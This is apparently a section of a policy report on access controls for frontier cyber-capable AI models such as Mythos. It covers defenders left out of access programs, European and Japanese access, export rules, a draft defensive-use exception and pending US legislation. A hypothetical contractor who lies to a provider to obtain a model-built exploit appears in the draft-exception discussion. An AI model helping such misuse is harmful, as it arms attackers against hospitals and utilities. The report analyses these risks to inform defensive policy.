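The two companies disagreed mainly about timing. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A short list makes sense for the first few weeks, when the makers of shared software can fix the flaws that affect the most people. After that, each month that other defenders wait leaves them less time to prepare before similar models spread. Anthropic took six months to go from 50 partners to open applications, about as long as its lead over open-weight models lasted.

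### Defenders without security staff

About 150 organizations from more than 15 countries joined Glasswing in June, but most hospitals and water utilities are too small to meet a test based on 100 million people. Ee and Kraprayoon call such defenders "trailing-edge organizations". They run important systems but have underinvested in security for years, and they compete for staff with banks that pay more. Many of them got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, a protection that cheap AI attacks could end.

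In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Many of the signers sell security products or AI models, but their estimate fits the measured lag of open-weight models.

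Permission to use a model does little for the smallest of these organizations. If a rural hospital with two IT employees got Mythos tomorrow, the model might report 300 flaws, most of them in products that the hospital bought and can't change. The employees would have to work out which reports were real, ask a dozen suppliers for patches and find time to install them while keeping the hospital's computers running.

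Cost is another barrier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A local government with thousands of old machines might find more flaws per dollar with a cheaper model, even if that model missed the subtlest ones.

Even CISA, the US government's own cyberdefense agency, did not get full access to the original Mythos until around June 10, two months after the first partners, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The White House had not yet given the agency clear rules for using it. This delay probably mattered more than most, because CISA advises many of the organizations that could not get the model themselves.

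Volunteer maintainers of open-source software already get too many bug reports. They need patches they can trust more than they need another way to find flaws. Independent researchers have the time and skill to use the models, but they couldn't apply for Mythos until Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and they still can't get the tiers meant for exploit development.

### Japanese banks and European agencies

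Japan got access through its finance minister. Satsuki Katayama met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 12, when several American banks already had Mythos. The next day, The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) reported that the country's three largest banking groups, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui, would soon get it too. On June 2, Katayama announced that Anthropic had given the Japanese government and some financial institutions access.

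The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) shows how much governments were involved in this. Katayama said the two finance ministries had agreed on the participants for some time, and she thanked the American side for keeping its promise. She described Anthropic as "a private company, at least in principle". She would not name the banks but said the group "does not mean all financial institutions". Smaller banks can be just as exposed, and customers' money moves between them and large banks every day.

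Katayama also doubted that access alone would be enough. She said the only American companies that could do all the testing themselves were ones like Microsoft or Apple. Others would depend on the outside firms that built their systems. Any list of banks that get access would therefore need to include those firms too.

The European Union had a harder time getting access to Mythos. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the European Commission said in May it had tried for weeks without success. Washington opposed a wider release on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms" and said Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington decided which models it could see. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission, European governments and businesses.

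Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer, in Anthropic's defense, that the company may have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit both leaks and bureaucracy. Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of such work, and the EU's AI Office did not. This is a fair reason to be careful with the AI Office, which regulates AI developers and wanted to evaluate the model, but a weaker reason to keep out European banks, which wanted to test their own systems.

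The complaints often treated these as one problem. If the AI Office gets Mythos, it can judge how dangerous the model is, but that won't make any bank's software safer. Some European officials were calmer about the delay. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told a parliamentary hearing on May 6 that companies were already repairing their software with less sophisticated models. At the same hearing, Despina Spanou of the Commission urged members not to neglect basic protections while they argued about Mythos. LaCasse notes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that 6 of the 27 member states had not yet put the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law.

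The American export controls of June confirmed the Europeans' fear of depending on Washington. When the Commerce Department partly relaxed the controls, certain US organizations regained access first, Euronews reported in *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). A European Commission spokesman had said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). British companies fared somewhat better than the EU's institutions. In June, the telecommunications company BT became the first British firm to publicly join Glasswing, according to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026).

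ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. Anthropic had promised the access in June, and the newer version 5.1 was still closed to the agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The practical loss was smaller than the political one because ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. The agency could use a capable model from one American developer when another refused access, but it would lose that alternative if the US government restricted both.

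### Who draws up the list

Anthropic chose the first partners, two finance ministries arranged Japan's access, and in June the Commerce Department made its own list of approved organizations. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded organization can do about it. She expects three bad consequences if nobody answers these questions.

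She calls the first one fragmentation. Each developer has its own tiers and its own idea of a trusted user, and some security researchers told people in her field that they didn't know what kind of access they had. Since October, both large programs have published requirements, which addresses part of this complaint. But a firm that Anthropic turns down can appeal only to Anthropic.

Hurel's second concern is exclusion. Countries that can't rely on American models may build their own or adopt Chinese open-weight ones. She points to regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. These projects are weak evidence that restrictions on Mythos push countries away from American models, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, two months before Mythos appeared. The June shutdown is better evidence, because it showed foreign customers that they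 could lose a model overnight.

The third is capture, by which she means that governments could shape what developers offer and to whom. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labeled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse a request, and trusted-partner status may be worth a lot of money to its rivals. On government access, Hurel contrasts the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand to evaluate a model, with the US executive order of June 2, which relies on a classified threshold.

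The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns more broadly that restrictions give a few companies and American agencies control over a technology that everyone will need. It favors putting the effort into better patching and sturdier systems, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

That concession matters because any restriction requires somebody to choose who gets access. Anyone who thinks hospitals should have Mythos but ransomware gangs shouldn't has already accepted a gatekeeper. Releasing the model to everybody is also a choice, and it too affects people who had no say. But the need for a gatekeeper doesn't justify secret rules. Developers could publish their criteria, explain refusals and let an outside body hear appeals, all without telling attackers anything useful. They could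 also agree to drop a restriction once a comparable open-weight model is available. Hurel similarly recommends starting with simple disclosure rules and adding formal standards later, since standards bodies work slowly.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

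Coordinated disclosure normally starts with telling a product's maker, but a mathematical method has no single maker, and thousands of companies build it into their products. The US government was a sensible first contact because its standards agency, NIST, had already issued replacements. These post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to them, and the companies supported this.

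Secrecy hurts defenders less here than it does with an ordinary software flaw, because a hospital can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. But it can't decide which of its systems to change first, because it doesn't know which algorithms are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably do know. Both have brought their own switch forward by years, to the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems earlier. Partial secrecy can also let rumors spread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

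Foreign governments also have reason for concern because the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The Shadow Brokers leak showed that it had kept serious software flaws for its own use. No public evidence suggests that it has exploited these weaknesses, but other countries have to trust that it hasn't. The Record reported in December that Britain did receive a briefing and that its cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery.

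The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, a few governments can keep the details to themselves for only a limited time, and allied defenders should hear soon which systems to replace first.

### Reaching the defenders who were left out

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make the most detailed proposal for reaching more defenders, a federal differential-access program. They want the White House's cyber and national security offices to lead a task force that identifies the systems most in need of protection. The government would then negotiate with developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agreements would cover current and future models, including cheap ones as well as the most capable.

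A federal program could also cover software that nobody else will repair. Federal agencies use software written only for the government, while Glasswing's partners work on commercial and open-source code. A company can't search software it has never seen for flaws, so agencies would have to do this themselves. But a federal program gives the government more say over who counts as a defender, which Hurel and the Stimson Center fear, so published criteria would matter even more than in a company's program.

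For small organizations, shared services look more promising than separate accounts. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies, industry groups and programs that CISA supports. One provider could run the model for 200 rural hospitals that mostly use the same products. Its staff would check each finding once and tell all 200 what to do. A break-in at the provider could expose every hospital it serves, but securing one provider well is easier than securing 200 separate accounts.

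For systems that hospitals and utilities can't easily patch, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest that national laboratories, developers and operators build AI tools that recommend other protections. For a scanner that no longer gets updates, a tool might recommend disconnecting it from the internet and allowing only two computers to reach it.

Somebody also has to adapt and deploy the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the task to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up the development and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. They want governments to pay for engineers to work temporarily inside hospitals and utilities, and perhaps for a national service program to train more of them. They point to the UPGRADE program of the US health research agency ARPA-H, which is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals' systems. One of its teams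 is building a full-scale digital copy of a hospital's systems, where engineers can test patches without endangering patients.

Governments could also offer help directly. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends grants, training and free public tools, along with AI versions of services that CISA already runs for other organizations. A service like this would probably help the rural hospital with two IT employees more than its own Mythos account would, because someone else would sort the findings. But the service would need a well-staffed agency to run it, and the Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

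## Which lessons from intrusion software apply to AI models?

The intrusion-software controls showed that a rule describing a hacking technique covers defenders along with attackers, and that lesson applies to AI models almost unchanged. The lessons about enforcement apply less well. Officials lose track of a program once someone sends it abroad, but the provider of a hosted model can watch each use and stop it. Competitors also catch up within months, so a badly written control on a model may do most of its harm before anyone corrects it.

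### How the two cases compare

| Feature | Intrusion software | Restricted AI model | The older lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the control covers | Tools and knowledge for one kind of program | A general-purpose system | Carries over, at a higher cost |
| How the rule defines it | By technique | By name, training effort or capability | Carries over |
| Who holds it | Thousands of researchers and companies | A few developers | Weakens |
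| Whether the supplier can see and stop its use | Not for copied files, often for spyware | Yes if hosted, no if published | Reverses for hosted models |
| How many suppliers exist | Hundreds of linked entities in many countries | A handful at the frontier | Weakens |
| How fast substitutes appear | At once for a copied exploit, more slowly for spyware | In about four to seven months | Carries over, with less time to fix mistakes |

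The 2013 controls covered too much, but they applied only to security work. The same AI model that writes exploits also fills in spreadsheets, so a control on the whole model, like the June order, affects people who have nothing to do with hacking.

Regulators can avoid describing techniques by setting a threshold on something measurable, such as the computation used to train a model. A US rule of January 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a threshold is clear and can't accidentally cover bug reports, but it doesn't measure how well a model hacks. A small model trained mainly on exploit writing could fall below the threshold, and a large one with little security training could exceed it.

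The 2015 American draft would have forced lone researchers to learn export law. A control on models falls first on a few rich developers, whose lawyers can handle the paperwork more easily. A bigger problem is that a control could shut out foreign staff whom a lab needs to repair a model's safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, and conclude that the June order locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models. That conclusion goes too far, because the order didn't cover foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents.

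The biggest difference between hosted AI models and intrusion software is that a hosted model's provider can see and stop its use. A licensing officer gets one chance to judge a buyer, before the sale. The provider can start a new user on limited access, watch what she does, and then widen the access or end it, so it can admit people a licensing officer would refuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see or stop how others use them, and the lesson from intrusion software applies in full.

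Spyware companies have moved between countries to find lenient regulators. A frontier AI developer can't move its data centers as easily, so a national rule is more likely to reach it. This also means that one government order can take a tool away from every defender who uses it.

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser say these announcements were responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained its model well before June 12. The order probably sent customers to substitutes that already existed.

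They also argue that denying access speeds up competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth came before the June order, and low prices probably explain much of it, so the figures show that customers have alternatives but not that export controls made them switch.

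The Wassenaar members took four years to correct their text. At the current pace, open-weight developers could match a restricted model and several of its successors in that time.

### New capabilities or dangerous ones

Officials also have to decide how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools would. Under a capability-based approach, the government restricts a model for having a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk approach in June when it pointed out that a small, older model could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

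The Wassenaar list contains a rough version of the incremental test, because it exempts software in the public domain. Controlling a program that anyone can download would burden honest exporters without keeping the program from attackers.

Hoefer gives the best argument for the other side. Nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is unique may act too late. The capability test is also easier to apply, because an incremental test requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer suspects that agencies will favor the broader approach for this reason, whether or not it is right.

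The irreversibility argument is much stronger for weights than for hosted access. If someone steals or publishes the weights, the loss is permanent, so a government can reasonably restrict their transfer based on what the model can do. A provider can withdraw hosted access in minutes, so officials have time to check whether the model offers anything new before cutting off its users. CAISI already measures this, but according to Hoefer, the government has no published standard that links test results to restrictions.

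### Five design rules

Rules should define what they restrict by use and user. The 2013 text had no condition about permission, so it did not distinguish a hired tester from a criminal hacker. The American rule of 2021 added such a condition. The June order selected users by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. It excluded a Canadian engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal. A user test also works only if it depends on facts the provider can verify, such as an employer, a contract or a record of reporting flaws.

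Defenders need their exemption on the day a control takes effect. They waited four years for it in the first case and about two weeks in the second. Officials may not have time to write exemptions in an emergency, so they could write a standard one beforehand and attach it to every emergency order.

Officials need to show practitioners the final wording of a control. Industry advisers raised no objection before the 2013 agreement, but they apparently saw different wording from the text that Wassenaar adopted. When BIS published its draft in 2015, it learned within two months what was wrong with it. Officials can do some of this consultation even when an order is secret. Katie Moussouris already advises the Commerce Department, so they could have consulted her before they acted in June.

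Decisions about access also have to be made faster than attacks develop. In October 2026, attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patches came out. A license that took 20 days, the British target for most applications in 2015, would have come too late to help. Anthropic's two-day target for its defensive tier would have taken half of the four days, so defenders are better off getting approval before an attack starts. A government that can stop access in an afternoon, as happened in June, should be able to restore it as quickly.

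Finally, people who lose access need reasons and a way to appeal. BIS explained its 2015 draft in public, and critics used that explanation to show the draft's flaws. The June letter didn't explain the risk it named, so Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy the government. Giving reasons can reveal a jailbreak or an intelligence source, but officials could share them privately with the developer and let a reviewer with a security clearance hear the appeal.

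### A draft exception for defenders

Suppose a future rule requires a license before a provider gives any foreign national access to a named model. An exception for defensive use, modeled on the American exception for cybersecurity tools, might read:

1. A provider may give a person access without a license so that she can find, confirm, report or repair vulnerabilities, respond to an incident, or test a system's security.
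2. She may test her own copy of a product. To test anyone else's system, she needs written permission from its owner, operator or administrator.
3. The exception doesn't cover people in embargoed or sanctioned countries, or anyone who works for the government of a country in Group D, which includes China and Vietnam.
4. It doesn't apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the model or its output against a system without permission.
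5. The provider must verify the user's identity and employer, keep records of her use, and be able to suspend her access at once.
6. The provider must decide within two days, or within four hours for an organization under attack. Anyone it refuses gets a reason and can appeal to a reviewer outside the company.
7. The exception covers use of a hosted model, but never a copy of its weights.

A freelance bug hunter in Vietnam has found the overlong-file-name crash in the hospital document program and wants an exploit that will convince the software maker. The exception covers her purpose, she needs nobody's permission because she is testing her own copy, and she doesn't work for the government. The provider checks her identity and can admit her within two days without a license. It may still decline to help with the exploit, because the exception lifts the government's license requirement but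 doesn't change the company's own rules.

If she also has a day job at a state-owned telephone company, the draft can exclude her, because BIS counts such companies as government users. A cautious provider would probably refuse her even though her bug hunting is private. Rewriting clause 3 to exclude only work done on a government's behalf would let her in, but it would also let in a military hacker who says he hunts bugs in the evenings.

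Clause 3 would exclude an intelligence contractor in Germany who admits that he builds exploits for the security service of a Group D country. Clause 4 would exclude him even if he worked for an allied service, because the service would use his exploits on people who haven't agreed to it. His employer would have to apply for a license, and officials would decide whether to grant it.

But he is likely to lie and tell the provider that he looks for bugs to earn rewards. He shows a real passport and proof that he was once credited with reporting a flaw. Like the bug hunter, he tests his own copy of the document program and types much the same requests. When the exploit works, he saves it and gives it to the security service. The provider has followed every clause, because it had no reason to know he was lying.

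A further clause could make this harder by requiring users to tell the software maker within a week about each flaw the model confirms. An honest bug hunter plans to do that anyway. The contractor would have to give up his zero-day or break the rule, and the provider could detect the violation because it hosts the model and can see which flaws the model has confirmed. He could still use the model to find the crash and finish the exploit elsewhere, or attack hospitals that are slow to install the patch. The provider would also have to keep records of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would want to steal.

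No wording can stop him from downloading an open-weight model instead, once one is good enough for the job.

### What American law controls now

American export rules have had no specific entry for model weights since November 19, 2026. BIS had created one, 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would have denied license applications by default.

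That control was usefully narrower than the June order. It covered copies of the weights, which nobody can take back, but not published models or customers' use of hosted ones. But the government never enforced it. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, then left it in the regulations for 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to decide for themselves whether to comply, based on the risk. Researchers had complained about the same kind of uncertainty in 2015.

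Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes the entry, which was a published control on model weights. Neither legal ground for the June letter depended on that entry, so BIS can presumably still control hosted models through unpublished letters, as it did in June.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with chips. Companies based in China could get around the ban on buying advanced American chips by renting them in another country's data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the new rule narrows the bureau's older position that remote use is not an export.

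It does so by regulating the chips themselves. An exporter needs a license if it knows a data center will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip power, and linked data centers count together. A data center that later takes on such a customer also needs a license. BIS also added a license requirement for shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

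The BIS rule only partly follows the design rules. It tests who the customer is, and from the first day it exempted the recommendation systems of shops and social media, which are a harmless use. But it took effect on publication, with public comments due afterwards, by January 19, 2027. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

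The rule could help defenders indirectly. If Chinese developers have less computing power, they may need longer to match the best American models, which would extend defenders' head start. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt this, because the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls. But it might have narrowed faster without them, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese developers.

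### Licensing models before release

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills deal with whether a developer may release a model, not which defenders may use it.

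Licensing model releases could work better than licensing exports of security tools. The 2015 draft rule was unworkable largely because companies would have needed so many licenses. A handful of frontier developers release a few major models a year, so a regulator could examine each one closely. But companies would again need too many licenses if the regulator also had to approve every user.

People with differing views support this kind of review. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in June for binding tests before release. Hashim and colleagues also favor a strong regulator and prefer the SAFE AI Act to the MONITOR Act, which they think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject export controls on deployed models but want more regulation at home. They point out that China requires a security assessment before a public launch, and that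 this has not stopped the industry, with more than 700 models having completed the filing by the end of 2025.

The Chinese example shows that review before release doesn't have to halt development. It offers little evidence that review keeps hacking tools from attackers, since Z.ai still published GLM-5.3. An American licensing law would also leave a gap, because it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights.

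Timing is the weakest part of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt models, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model before the new standards were in place, which is close to what happened in June. That delay is also more than twice the current lead over open-weight models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and limits the emergency power to "serious and immediate danger." The Act's sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could add an exemption for defenders that takes effect on the same day as the emergency power.

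The same addition would improve a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If the emergency were a cyberattack, hospitals might be using that model to defend themselves.

Two smaller bills deal more directly with access. A bipartisan proposal would have NIST write guidance against distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defense, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier models through a $100 million pilot program at CISA, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers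 its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). Gottheimer's bill is the only one of these whose main purpose is to give defenders access to the models. A small water utility would benefit most if some of the money also paid for people to check the models' findings and install the patches.
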